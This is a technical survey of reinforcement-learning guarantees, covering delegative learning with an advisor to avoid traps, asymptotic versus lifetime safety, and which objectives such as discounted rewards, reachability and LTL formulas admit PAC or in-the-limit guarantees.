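Kosoy uses two tiny environments to show why an agent needs outside knowledge. In the first, action a gives a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. The second swaps the two actions. The agent can't tell which environment it is in before it chooses, and it can't undo a wrong choice. Every algorithm's regret therefore grows in proportion to time in at least one of them.

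In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent has one extra action: it can let an advisor act in its place and watch what the advisor does. Kosoy assumes that the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value and that in every state it takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. The advisor doesn't have to be good at the task. In a bandit, for example, where no action does lasting damage, an advisor that chooses at random meets both assumptions.

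The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It draws a hypothesis, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the optimal policy for it. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, and takes an action only if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis that remains. Otherwise, it delegates. In the two-environment example, neither action passes this check at first, so the agent delegates once. It sees the advisor choose a, rules out the second environment and safely plays a from then on.

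Kosoy proved a bound on regret measured from the beginning of the run, so falling into a trap counts in full. As a fraction of total value, the regret is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If the agent looks sixteen times further ahead, the regret bound halves and the bound on delegations doubles. The constant grows with the number of hypotheses, and 100 times as many hypotheses make the regret bound more than 1,000 times as large.

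This finite bound holds only for an MDP with finitely many states and a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one. The agent's settings depend on γ, so the designer has to decide in advance how far ahead the agent will look. The agent might also discard the true hypothesis and then take a fatal action, a risk that the regret bound limits but does not remove.

Cohen and colleagues (2020) constructed Mentee, an agent for general computable environments. It resembles Inq but explores by handing control to a mentor, which it does more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that the probability of deferring tends to zero and that Mentee's value is eventually at least as high as the mentor's. In a simulated 10 × 10 grid with traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson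 sampling or the mentor.

The guarantee also compares Mentee with its mentor from the agent's present position. If Mentee falls into a trap, the guarantee still holds, because the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that the agent may still end up in disaster if it generalises wrongly when acting for itself.

### Safe eventually, or safe for a lifetime

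Michael Cohen discussed a related limitation in the post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*. Suppose a machine correctly learns what people value from its observations. Some sequence of observations would presumably lead it to conclude that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays occasionally flip bits in computer memory, so they have a tiny but positive probability of writing exactly that sequence. Nobody can therefore say that the machine is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. In the long run, the proportion of flipped bits settles at a very low level, which a competent learner should handle, so the machine is presumably still safe asymptotically. Cohen considers the risk from cosmic rays acceptable, but that leaves open what designers should try to prove if they can't prove lifetime safety with certainty.

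Kosoy answered that delegative reinforcement learning is safe "not just asymptotically", because it has a regret bound. Another commenter objected to the post's title, saying the post showed only that concrete results beyond asymptotic ones were lacking. They thought a PAC guarantee should be possible in MDPs but probably not in general environments.

Kosoy replied that the results might extend beyond finite MDPs if the advisor's behaviour never left the agent needing too long to return to the best course. Kosoy answered the objection that returning is usually impossible in the real world by saying that most reasonable-looking actions have no important irreversible consequences. If so, the assumption and the guarantee would both hold approximately.

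This seems the more useful target. The cosmic-ray argument shows only that certainty is impossible, and a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ can include such accidents in δ. Asymptotic safety is too weak, because a machine that did irreversible harm in its first week and none afterwards would satisfy it. The weak point of Kosoy's answer is its reliance on an advisor. The original assumptions exclude a human advisor who sometimes makes fatal mistakes, although Kosoy described an extension that allows a small probability of them.

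### Preferring the best average

A designer could also give up asymptotic optimality and aim for Bayes-optimality instead. A Bayesian agent weighs the possible benefit of an experiment against the chance that it will be fatal, and may decide never to run it. Given their theorem, Cohen and colleagues (2020) consider AIXI's decision to stop exploring reasonable.

This makes safety depend on the prior. In Kosoy's two environments, a Bayesian agent that starts with equal probabilities falls into the trap half the time. It needs more knowledge to avoid the trap reliably, and an advisor can provide it. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents keep the surroundings safe enough for children to survive their mistakes until they know which risks to avoid.

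Even without traps, a Bayes-optimal agent can earn more reward on average than an asymptotically optimal one for a long time. Leike and colleagues describe a class of bandits where this happens. Suppose the class has 1,000 equally likely bandits, each with 1,001 arms. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.999. One other arm, different in each bandit, gives 1, and the rest give 0. If γ is 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm, so it gets 0.001 less than the best arm would give at every step. Thompson sampling, resampling after every pull, tries about 500 arms on average before it finds the best one, and loses about 500 in total reward. It is asymptotically optimal, unlike the Bayes-optimal agent, but its total reward remains lower on average until about step 500,000.

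## Which objectives allow a guarantee in finite time

Traps and a very large class of environments caused most of the difficulties for general agents. To remove both, suppose that the environment is a finite MDP, the learner practises in a simulator it can restart at will, and only its final policy counts. For some objectives, the designer can then calculate in advance how many samples the learner needs for a near-optimal policy, but no such number exists for others, including one as simple as "eventually reach the goal".

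### Five ways to score a run

The table shows how five objectives score an infinite run, where rₖ is the reward at step k. In the examples, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers.

| Objective | Score of a run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon | r₀ + r₁ + … + r_(H−1) | Parcels delivered in the first 500 steps |
| Discounted | r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | Parcels delivered, each losing 1% of its value per step of delay |
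| Limit-average | The limit of (r₀ + … + r_(T−1))/T as T grows | Parcels per step in the long run |
| Reachability | 1 if the run ever visits a target state, otherwise 0 | Whether the robot ever gets to the charging station |
| LTL | 1 if the run satisfies a formula, otherwise 0 | Whether it gets to the station and never hits an obstacle |

Under the last two objectives, a policy's value is its probability of success.

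LTL formulas combine basic facts about the current state using "and", "or", "not" and four time operators: "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". Reachability is the formula "eventually goal". Keeping a pole balanced is "always upright", while swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is "eventually always upright". The order of the operators matters, because "always eventually upright" only requires the pendulum to be upright infinitely often.

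*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) recommends such formulas because designing rewards is tedious and error-prone. It also points out that a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express some simple tasks. For example, a robot that has to go somewhere and come back passes through the same places on both legs, so the reward would have to depend on which leg it is on.

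### A limit in the objective and a limit in the learning

The limit-average and "eventually" objectives each contain a limit, which is easy to confuse with the limit in an asymptotic guarantee. The objective's limit concerns a single infinite run under one fixed policy, while the guarantee's limit concerns how good a sequence of policies becomes as the learner collects more samples.

Suppose a policy reaches the goal with probability 0.001 at each step. It takes 1,000 steps on average, but its reachability value is exactly 1 because it almost surely gets there. A lucky learner could return this policy after ten samples. Conversely, an objective that depends on a single step may take a long time to learn. In the two-armed bandit described earlier, each pull gave its reward immediately, but learner B still took a million steps to settle on the better arm.

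The two limits affect each other because a learner observes only finite pieces of runs. If the score can depend on what happens much later, those pieces may provide little information about the score.

### Two environments that look the same

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Stay upright for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "always stay upright" and "eventually reach the goal" are not.

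Finitary formulas are learnable because they reduce to a finite-horizon reward problem, for which PAC algorithms already exist. The proof that other formulas are not learnable uses two small MDPs. Each has two actions, a start state, and a goal and a dead end that the agent can't leave. In the first MDP, action 1 leads to the goal with probability p, and action 2 leads to the dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in the start state. The second MDP swaps the two actions.

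The objective is "eventually goal". In either MDP, always choosing the right action has value 1, and always choosing the wrong one has value 0.

1. The two MDPs produce identical data until some try takes the agent out of the start state. The probability that N tries reveal nothing is (1 − p)^N.
2. Any policy's values in the two MDPs add up to 1, because the agent eventually leaves the start state, and an exit that leads to the goal in one MDP leads to the dead end in the other. So no policy is within ε of optimal in both if ε is below 1/2. A policy that reacts to what it sees does no better, because the first informative event ends the attempt.
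3. A learner that has seen nothing useful therefore fails with probability at least 1/2 in one of the MDPs. To keep the overall probability of failure at or below δ in both, it needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) tries. For δ = 0.05, this is about 2,300 tries if p is 0.001, and 2.3 million if p is one in a million.
4. A PAC guarantee has to fix N from ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. None of these depends on p, so for any N there is a value of p that makes N too small.

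With N = 1,000, the probability of learning nothing is 0.37 if p is 0.001 and 0.999 if p is one in a million.

Yang and colleagues' definition of PAC-learnable requires N to grow no faster than a polynomial in these quantities. But Jothimurugan and colleagues stress that the impossibility holds for any bound, however fast it grows, and step 4 shows why. For each fixed p, the learner almost surely sees an exit eventually, after 1/p tries on average. So a pointwise guarantee is still possible even though a uniform one is not.

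In the earlier classification example, misclassifying the rare point did less harm because the point had probability ε, so the mistake added only ε to the error rate. Under a reachability objective, a rare event can matter as much as a common one, because the run continues until it happens.

The argument extends to every formula that is not finitary. For each one, Yang and colleagues (2021) find a loop that a run can follow for any number of steps before taking an exit that changes whether the formula is satisfied. For "always upright", the loop is staying upright and the exit is falling. For "eventually goal", the loop is staying away from the goal and the exit is reaching it. They then build a pair of MDPs around the loop, with an exit probability of p.

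The limit-average objective has the same problem. If the goal gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other states give 0, the right action has a long-run average reward of 1 and the wrong one has 0. The learner again has to choose without having seen anything useful.

Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on the two MDPs, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of finding a near-optimal policy rose sharply as p fell. A user who doesn't know p can't tell how many samples will be enough.

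### The same environments with discounting

Now let the score be γ^k if the agent reaches the goal at step k and 0 if it never does. The right action then has a value of γp/(1 − γ + γp), and the wrong action still has a value of 0. With γ = 0.99 and p = one in a million, choosing the wrong action lowers the expected score by only about 0.0001, compared with 1 under reachability, because an agent that discounts the future gains almost nothing from a goal a million steps away.

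The table shows the position after 1,000 tries. To calculate the expected loss, we assume a learner that has seen nothing tosses a coin to pick an action.

| p | Chance of having seen nothing | Cost of the wrong action, reachability | Cost of the wrong action, discounted | Expected loss, reachability | Expected loss, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00004 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |
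| 0.001 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.017 |
| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.0098 | 0.45 | 0.0044 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 0.00005 |

Under discounting, the expected loss is largest at intermediate values of p, because the learner soon sees an exit if p is large and the choice hardly matters if p is tiny. For any p, the expected loss is at most about 0.017 after 1,000 tries and about 0.0018 after 10,000. Under reachability, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to 1/2 after any number of tries.

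But discounting may also change which policy is best. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe an agent that can either gamble or wait. If it gambles, it immediately reaches the goal or a dead end, with probability 1/2 each. If it waits, it enters a state from which it moves to the goal with a small probability q at each step. Under reachability, waiting is better, with a value of 1 compared with 0.5 for the gamble. With γ = 0.99, however, the gamble is better whenever q is below about 1%. For example, if q is 0.001, the gamble has a value of 0.495 and waiting has a value of 0.089.

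Raising γ to 0.9999 lowers this threshold to about 0.01%, but for every γ some q still falls below the threshold. So a designer who wants the robot to reach the goal eventually can't choose a safe value of γ without knowing something about the transition probabilities.

### Continuous objectives

A discounted objective allows a guarantee because late events can change the score only slightly. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) generalizes this observation by proving that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a number H such that any two runs that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. H may depend on the objective and on ε, but not on the environment's probabilities.

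Finite-horizon objectives meet the condition, and so does the discounted score above. With γ = 0.99, two runs that agree for 459 steps have discounted scores within 0.01 of each other. Reachability does not meet it, because two runs can agree through step H, after which one reaches the goal and the other never does. The limit-average objective also fails, since two runs can agree for a billion steps and still have long-run averages of 0 and 1. An LTL score is always 0 or 1, so two scores that differ by less than 1 must be equal. An LTL objective is therefore uniformly continuous exactly when its formula is finitary.

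The proof turns any uniformly continuous objective into a finite-horizon one.

1. Choose H so that whatever happens after step H changes the score by only a small fraction of ε.
2. Replace each run's score with the score of its first H steps followed by some fixed, arbitrary continuation.
3. Treat the whole history so far as the current state, and give a single reward at step H equal to the new score.
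4. Apply an existing PAC algorithm for finite-horizon rewards.

Step 3 is very wasteful because even with three states, two actions and H = 459, there are more than 10³⁵⁷ possible histories. The theorem shows that a finite bound exists, but this construction isn't a practical way to learn. Much more efficient methods were already known for ordinary discounted rewards.

The continuity condition guarantees that a suitable H exists, but H may not be computable. Yang and colleagues (2023) therefore proved a second version for computable objectives, meaning those whose score a program can approximate to any accuracy by reading enough of the run. For these objectives, another program can calculate H, so the learner can be a real algorithm with a bounded running time. This avoids the uncomputable waiting times seen earlier with context-free languages.

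The theorem covers several objectives whose PAC-learnability was previously unknown. One is geometric LTL, in which each "always" or "eventually" expires with a fixed probability at every step. If "eventually goal" has a 1% chance of expiring at each step, its score is essentially the discounted score with γ = 0.99. Others are reward schemes that approach a given LTL objective as their discount factors approach 1. For any fixed discount factors, these schemes are PAC-learnable, although the LTL objective itself may not be.

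Uniform continuity is sufficient for PAC-learnability but not necessary. Yang and colleagues give the example of an objective that assigns 0 to the run abaabaaab…, in which the blocks of a's keep getting longer, and 1 to every other run. It isn't continuous, because a run can follow this pattern for any number of steps and then depart from it. But in a finite MDP, a policy that looks only at the current state has zero probability of producing the pattern, since that would require remembering an ever larger count. A learner can therefore return any such policy without sampling, and it will be optimal. Yang and colleagues know of no similar objective in the literature, and they conjecture that their condition covers most of the PAC-learnable objectives in use.

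### Knowing the smallest probability

A designer who needs reachability or another LTL objective can get a PAC guarantee by using some knowledge of the environment. In the two MDPs, knowing a lower bound on p is enough. If p is at least 0.001, an action that leads somewhere has less than a 5% chance of showing no effect in 3,000 tries.

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, use a lower bound on the smallest transition probability to handle reachability in any finite MDP. Their algorithm keeps a lower and an upper estimate of the probability of reaching the goal from each state, and narrows the gap between them as data arrive. In a group of states where the agent can circle forever, each state's upper estimate may stay at 1 merely because its neighbours' estimates are 1. The algorithm therefore lowers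 the upper estimates for the whole group to that of its best exit. This is safe only if the algorithm hasn't missed an exit, and the bound makes it possible to rule that out with high confidence.

A guarantee of this kind can still be useless in practice. According to Ashok and colleagues, an earlier method that relied on the same knowledge could need to simulate for longer than the age of the universe before updating a single estimate, even for a system with 12 states. Their own algorithm often gives reasonably precise results within minutes. Users can stop it at any time, but the interval it returns may then be too wide to be informative.

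Designers sometimes know such a bound. Ashok and colleagues mention chemical reaction systems, for which bounds on reaction rates are typically known, and models written in PRISM, a language for describing probabilistic systems, where one can read the bound from the model's description. In both cases someone already has a good model of the system. It is much harder to see how a designer would get the bound for a robot in a building full of people.

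A wrong bound is dangerous because the mistake may not show up in the data. Suppose the designer assumes that p is at least 0.001 when it is one in a million. After 3,000 tries of each action, the agent will almost certainly still be in the start state. The algorithm will conclude with high confidence that the goal is out of reach, although repeating the right action would eventually reach it with probability 1.

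Even a correct bound may allow very long waits. *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) describes a chain of states in which each step either advances the agent by one place or sends it back to the start. If both outcomes have probability 1/2 and the chain has 31 states, the agent needs about two billion steps on average to reach the end, the same as the number of coin tosses needed to get 30 heads in a row.

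### Knowing how long a run takes to settle

*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) instead assumes knowledge of a time T, which it calls the ε-recurrence time and later papers call a mixing time. Under every policy that always chooses the same action in the same state, the probability is at least 1 − ε that by step T a run has entered a set of states it will never leave and has visited each of them at least twice. What a run has done by step T is therefore a good guide to what it will do forever.

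Their algorithm assumes that any action it hasn't tried often enough leads to certain success, so its policy keeps heading for unexplored parts of the environment. It stops when the policy can no longer reach any of them within T steps. The number of steps on which the policy is far from optimal is at most of the order of |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The algorithm works for all ω-regular objectives, which include all LTL objectives.

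Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid where the agent had to keep visiting two cells while avoiding a trap. The problem had 12 states, four actions and a T of 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula requires about 71 million observations of each action in each state. Even that many observations guarantee only that the policy's success probability is within 0.3 of the best possible, with 90% confidence. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they saw it return was optimal. They concluded that the theory may greatly overestimate how much data is needed.

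A designer who knows only the smallest transition probability can use it to bound T, but the bound may be very loose. For 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, which fits the grid's rules, the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the actual T is 19. Ashok and colleagues note that calculating a mixing time exactly is at least as hard as solving the original problem and requires complete knowledge of the system.

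Jothimurugan and colleagues say a guarantee is also possible if the designer knows which transitions can occur. The designer could then tell the two MDPs apart immediately, because they would know which action can lead to the goal. But this knowledge wouldn't help if both actions could lead to either outcome, with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the goal for one action and 9 to 1 against it for the other. The learner would again have to wait for an exit. Ashok and colleagues point out that the algorithm that uses this assumption also needs the mixing time.

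### Choosing how long to wait

Svoboda and colleagues base their guarantee on the expected conditional distance (ECD), the average number of steps a policy takes to reach the target, with runs that never reach it counted as zero. If this average is L, the probability that the policy first reaches the target after step L/ε is at most ε. So a learner that ignores everything after that step underestimates the policy's chance of success by at most ε, and reachability becomes a finite-horizon problem. For L = 100 and ε = 0.01, the horizon is 10,000 steps.

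Svoboda and colleagues gave an algorithm whose sample requirement is polynomial in the ECD and the other usual quantities. They also proved that in some environments the number of mistakes must grow in proportion to the ECD. For example, if the only important decision lies at the end of a path that takes a million steps on average, the learner can't find out which choice is right until it gets there.

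In the two MDPs, the right policy's ECD is 1/p, so knowing it is equivalent to knowing p. But Svoboda and colleagues argue that the user can choose a limit on the ECD without knowing anything about the environment. The learner is then compared only with policies within this limit.

This guarantee holds in every environment, but it may be very weak. Suppose p is one in a million and the user sets the limit at 1,000 steps. Always choosing the right action has an ECD of a million, so the limit excludes it. The best policy within the limit tries the right action about 45,000 times and then switches to the wrong one forever, reaching the goal with probability about 4%. With a tolerance of 0.05, even always choosing the wrong action therefore counts as near-optimal. As with discounting, the user gets a guarantee by giving up on goals that take too long to reach.

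A horizon that is too short can also favour the wrong action. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the ECD to games in which one player tries to reach a target and the other tries to prevent it. In one example, the defender can either end the game immediately and lose with probability 80%, or stall and lose with probability 0.1% at each step. Stalling forever means certain defeat, but stalling for 1,000 steps loses with probability of only about 63%, so a learner with that horizon would stall. Ending the game looks better only if the horizon exceeds about 1,600 steps. The ECD of this game is 1,001, from which Asadi and colleagues would set a horizon of about 20,000 steps for a tolerance of 0.1.

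They leave estimating the ECD in a realistic model to future work. Their only general bound is (1/p)^|S|, where p is now the smallest transition probability. This bound is exponential in the number of states. Palasamudram and colleagues observe that all these parameters are typically unknown, and instead have the learner guess ever smaller values for the smallest transition probability. This gives a guarantee only in the limit, because the learner never finds out when its guess is small enough.

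## What "learned in the limit" means for long-run objectives

A designer who knows nothing about the transition probabilities cannot get a PAC guarantee for reachability or most other LTL objectives. A weaker guarantee is that the learner's policies eventually approach the optimum. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines this formally. At each step the learner either resets the simulator or takes an action in it, and then outputs a policy. The learner converges in the limit if, in every finite MDP and for every objective in the class, the values of these policies tend to the optimal value with probability 1. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward to expect from each action in each state, does this for discounted rewards. Alur and colleagues knew of no algorithm that did it for LTL and left open whether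 one exists.

### Why discounted rewards cannot replace the goal

Alur and colleagues proved that no set of rewards guarantees that maximising them also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, even for "eventually goal" and even if the rewards may depend on the whole history. This rules out the obvious plan of choosing such rewards and then running Q-learning. The earlier choice between gambling and waiting showed that one natural set of rewards fails.

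The difficulty is that the designer has to fix the rewards and γ before knowing the transition probabilities. Suppose the agent chooses once between two actions. Action 1 leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. Action 2 leads to a waiting room, from which the agent moves to the goal with probability q at each step.

1. If p is 1 and q is 0, only action 1 reaches the goal, so its discounted reward must exceed that of action 2 by some margin. Say that rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and the margin is 1, out of a largest possible total of 100.
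2. Now raise q to one in a million. The agent will almost certainly spend the next 528 steps in the waiting room, and all the rewards after that are worth at most 0.5. The change adds less than 0.6 to the expected total for action 2.
3. Lower p to 0.999. This costs action 1 at most 0.1.
4. Action 1 still has the higher discounted reward. But it now reaches the goal with probability 0.999, while action 2 reaches it with probability 1.

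A smaller margin or a larger γ only means that the probabilities have to change by less.

Other researchers had found reward schemes that work for any LTL formula once γ is close enough to 1, but how close it must be depends on the transition probabilities. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) also criticizes earlier LTL methods because their optimality depends on settings that nobody knows how to choose in practice.

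Alur and colleagues relate the problem to robustness. With discounted rewards, a policy that is optimal for slightly wrong transition probabilities is still nearly optimal for the true ones, but with an LTL objective it may be worthless. If the objective is "always safe", repeating an action forever has a value of 1 when the action is safe with probability 1 at each step, and a value of 0 when that probability is 0.999999. A tiny error in estimating the probability can therefore make the worst policy look like the best.

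### Rewards with a memory

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) answered the open question in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* by translating LTL into limit-average rewards instead. They begin with an example where this also seems to fail. A car can stay on the road or drive to a petrol station and back, and it must visit the station exactly once. If the reward at each step depends only on what the car is doing at that step, a car that visits once and then stays on the road forever has the same long-run average reward as one that never visits, because a single visit doesn't change the average. No choice of these rewards can distinguish success from failure, even if the designer knows every transition probability.

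A reward machine solves this problem. It has finitely many internal states, runs alongside the environment, and sets each reward using its own state as well as the environment's. For the petrol station, it tracks whether the car has visited zero times, once, or more than once, and gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is one. The long-run average reward is then 1 if the car visits exactly once, whether at step 10 or step one million, and 0 otherwise.

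For some formulas, a policy can earn a higher average reward by counting visits and yet be less likely to satisfy the formula. Suppose the formula is "always eventually at the station" and the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends there. A policy that is certain to pass through the station once every 1,000 steps satisfies the formula with probability 1, but its average reward is only 0.001. Another policy has a 90% chance of parking at the station for good and a 10% chance of breaking down on the way. It satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, and its expected average reward is also 0.9. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine can avoid such reversals in every MDP if its only input is whether the agent is at the station.

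Le and colleagues' machine also takes the states and actions as input. It gives a reward of 1 for each step that the agent keeps to an approved circuit. An approved circuit is a set of states with one action assigned to each, where following those actions keeps the agent inside the set and satisfies the formula. The policy that passes the station every 1,000 steps now has an average reward of 1. The machine has to specify an action in each state because otherwise the agent could stay in one part of the circuit and still collect the reward.

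The learner doesn't know in advance which transitions are possible, so the machine stores every transition it has seen and computes the circuits from them. If a transition that leads out of a circuit is missing, an agent that stays on the circuit will almost surely encounter it, and the machine will then revise its circuits. Le and colleagues proved that a policy's average reward is never higher than its probability of satisfying the formula, and that the best achievable values of the two are equal. A policy within ε of optimal for the rewards is therefore within ε of optimal for the formula.

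The translation produces very large machines. The petrol station example has two places and three possible counts, which make six combinations. Each combination has two actions, and each action has two conceivable destinations, so there are 24 conceivable transitions and about 17 million possible lists of them.

### Letting the discount factor rise

The remaining step was to learn policies for limit-average rewards, and no earlier algorithm was known to converge for such rewards in every finite MDP. Le and colleagues' algorithm works in stages. In stage k, it runs a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards with γ = 1 − 1/k, a tolerance of 1/k and a failure probability of 1/k².

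The proof relies on Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. Every finite MDP has a Blackwell optimal policy that depends only on the current state, and this policy also has the highest long-run average reward.

In the earlier choice between gambling and waiting, waiting is better in the long run. It also has the higher discounted reward when γ exceeds 1/(1 + q), where q is the chance of reaching the goal at each step. If q is 0.001, γ exceeds this threshold from stage 1,002 onward. By then the difference in discounted reward is about 0.25 if the goal gives a reward of 1 per step. This is far more than the tolerance of 1/1,002, so every successful stage from then on returns the right policy. If q is one in a million, this starts at stage 1,000,002.

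Some later stages may still fail, but the failure probabilities 1/k² have a finite sum, so almost surely only finitely many do. Le and colleagues' theorem follows, which states that almost surely every policy from some stage onward is exactly optimal. Together with the translation, the theorem shows that LTL objectives can be learned in the limit. But the designer doesn't know q, so they can't tell whether the wait will be a thousand stages or a million. Le and colleagues reported no experiments.

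### Guessing the smallest probability

Palasamudram and colleagues found a way to do without rewards. They consider only reachability, because every LTL objective reduces to it. One first finds the states from which the agent can satisfy the formula with probability 1, and then maximises the probability of reaching one of them. Finding these states requires knowing only which transitions are possible.

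Their algorithm guesses the smallest transition probability, so the designer doesn't have to supply a lower bound on it. In stage k, the guess p, the tolerance ε and the failure probability δ are all 1/2^k. Each stage has three steps.

1. The algorithm simulates many runs from the starting state. At each step it takes a random action with a fixed probability μ, and otherwise an action that looked best in the previous stage.
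2. It estimates the transition probabilities and looks for regions where the agent can circle forever. It treats a region as closed once it has tried the actions there so often that an exit of probability p would almost certainly have shown up.
3. It calculates lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the target, and outputs the policy that looks best.

The proof uses two milestones, neither of which is available to the algorithm. One is K_PAC, the first stage where the guess for the smallest probability is no larger than the true value. If the true value is 0.001, K_PAC is 10, and if it is one in a million, K_PAC is 20. From then on, each stage returns a policy within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, provided it simulates enough runs.

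The second milestone, K_opt, depends on the gap between the highest policy value and the next highest. The algorithm considers only policies that choose one fixed action in each state. With five states and two actions there are 32 of them, so the gap must be greater than zero. Once ε is smaller than the gap, any policy within ε of optimal must be optimal. K_opt is the first stage where ε is this small and K_PAC has passed. With a smallest probability of 0.001 and a gap of 0.01, K_opt is 10.

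From K_opt onward, stage k returns a suboptimal policy with probability at most 1/2^k, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, almost surely only finitely many stages fail. In the example, the chance of any failure from stage 10 onward is at most 1 in 512. Palasamudram and colleagues sometimes write that only optimal policies appear after K_opt. This is slightly too strong, because K_opt is fixed and the last failure occurs at a random stage that may come later.

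Guessing an unknown parameter is an older idea. R-max is a PAC algorithm that needs to know a mixing time, and Le and colleagues recall that its inventors suggested trying ever larger values. This gives policies within a fixed ε of optimal, but it was unclear how to reach exact optimality, because the mixing time depends on ε. The smallest transition probability does not depend on ε, so an algorithm that guesses it instead can shrink the guess and ε together.

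### Whether the newer guarantee is stronger

Palasamudram and colleagues call their guarantee "significantly stronger" than asymptotic convergence. They write that Le and colleagues proved only that the policies get arbitrarily close to optimal, whereas their own algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies.

This claim is wrong. Le and colleagues already prove that every policy is exactly optimal from some stage onward. Even if their theorem covered only values, the stronger result would follow for any learner that chooses among finitely many policies. Once the value of its policy stays closer to the optimum than the gap, the policy must be optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues use the same argument to define K_opt.

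The two kinds of convergence do differ for learners that may output randomised policies. In the choice above, a learner could gamble with probability 1/k at stage k, and its value would tend to the optimum without reaching it. Le and colleagues' definition of a memoryless policy allows randomisation, but their proof treats the set of such policies as finite, so it covers only deterministic ones. This gap is easy to fix by having each stage return a deterministic policy.

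The 2026 paper adds a more direct method, a bound on the gap in terms of the MDP, and an implementation. It also criticises Le and colleagues for relying on discount factors, which are not part of the MDP. But the threshold the discount factor must pass is a property of the MDP, as the formula 1/(1 + q) shows. Neither learner detects when it has passed its threshold.

*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) treats the two guarantees as equivalent. Bansal also co-wrote the paper that contains the stronger claim.

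Palasamudram and colleagues also compare their result with *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications*, whose guarantee they call significantly weaker because it lets the learner use suboptimal policies infinitely often. This is correct about the sequence of policies, as learner A from the bandit example shows, but a small change to the learner removes much of the difference. Suppose a learner uses one of finitely many policies in each episode, and on almost every run its average loss per episode tends to zero. Every suboptimal policy loses at least the gap each time, so the share of episodes with suboptimal policies must also tend to zero. If the learner outputs the policy it has used most often, that policy is optimal from some episode onward. For learner A, it is optimal from the third step onward.

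| Guarantee | Requirement, with probability 1 | Can suboptimal policies recur forever? | With finitely many candidate policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values converge | The value of the policy handed over tends to the optimum | Yes, if their values approach the optimum | Equivalent to exact optimality after some stage |
| Exact optimality after some stage | Every policy from some stage onward is optimal | No | – |
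| Vanishing regret | The average loss per episode tends to zero | Yes, in a shrinking share of episodes if their losses do not shrink | The most-used policy is optimal after some episode |

The 2026 guarantee also doesn't imply vanishing regret if one counts what happens during learning. The algorithm explores with the same probability μ in every stage. Suppose the goal lies at the end of a ten-step corridor, and at each step one of two actions leads to a dead end. With μ = 0.1, the learner takes the wrong action on 5% of steps even when it knows the way, so about 40% of its practice runs will fail no matter how long it trains. These failures don't matter in a simulator, but a user whose robot learns while it works would prefer vanishing regret.

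Such a user still could not calculate in advance how much the robot will lose. If a regret bound could be computed beforehand for every LTL objective and every MDP of a given size, drawing one of the policies at random would yield a PAC guarantee, and no such guarantee exists.

### How small the gap can be

Palasamudram and colleagues bound the gap from below when all transition probabilities are fractions. For each state and action, take the smallest common denominator of the probabilities, and let D be the largest of these denominators. The values of two policies from the same state are then either equal or differ by at least

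(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The proof also assumes that every policy eventually ends the run.

The value of a policy solves a set of linear equations, so it is itself a fraction, with denominator at most (2D)^(|A||S|) · 2^|S|. Two different fractions with denominators up to B differ by at least 1/B², which gives the bound.

Suppose there are five states and two actions, and D = 10, so every probability could be a multiple of one tenth. Then B is about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and the bound on the gap is about 10⁻²⁹. The tolerance 1/2^k first falls below this bound at stage 97, but K_PAC is at most 4, because no transition probability is below 0.1.

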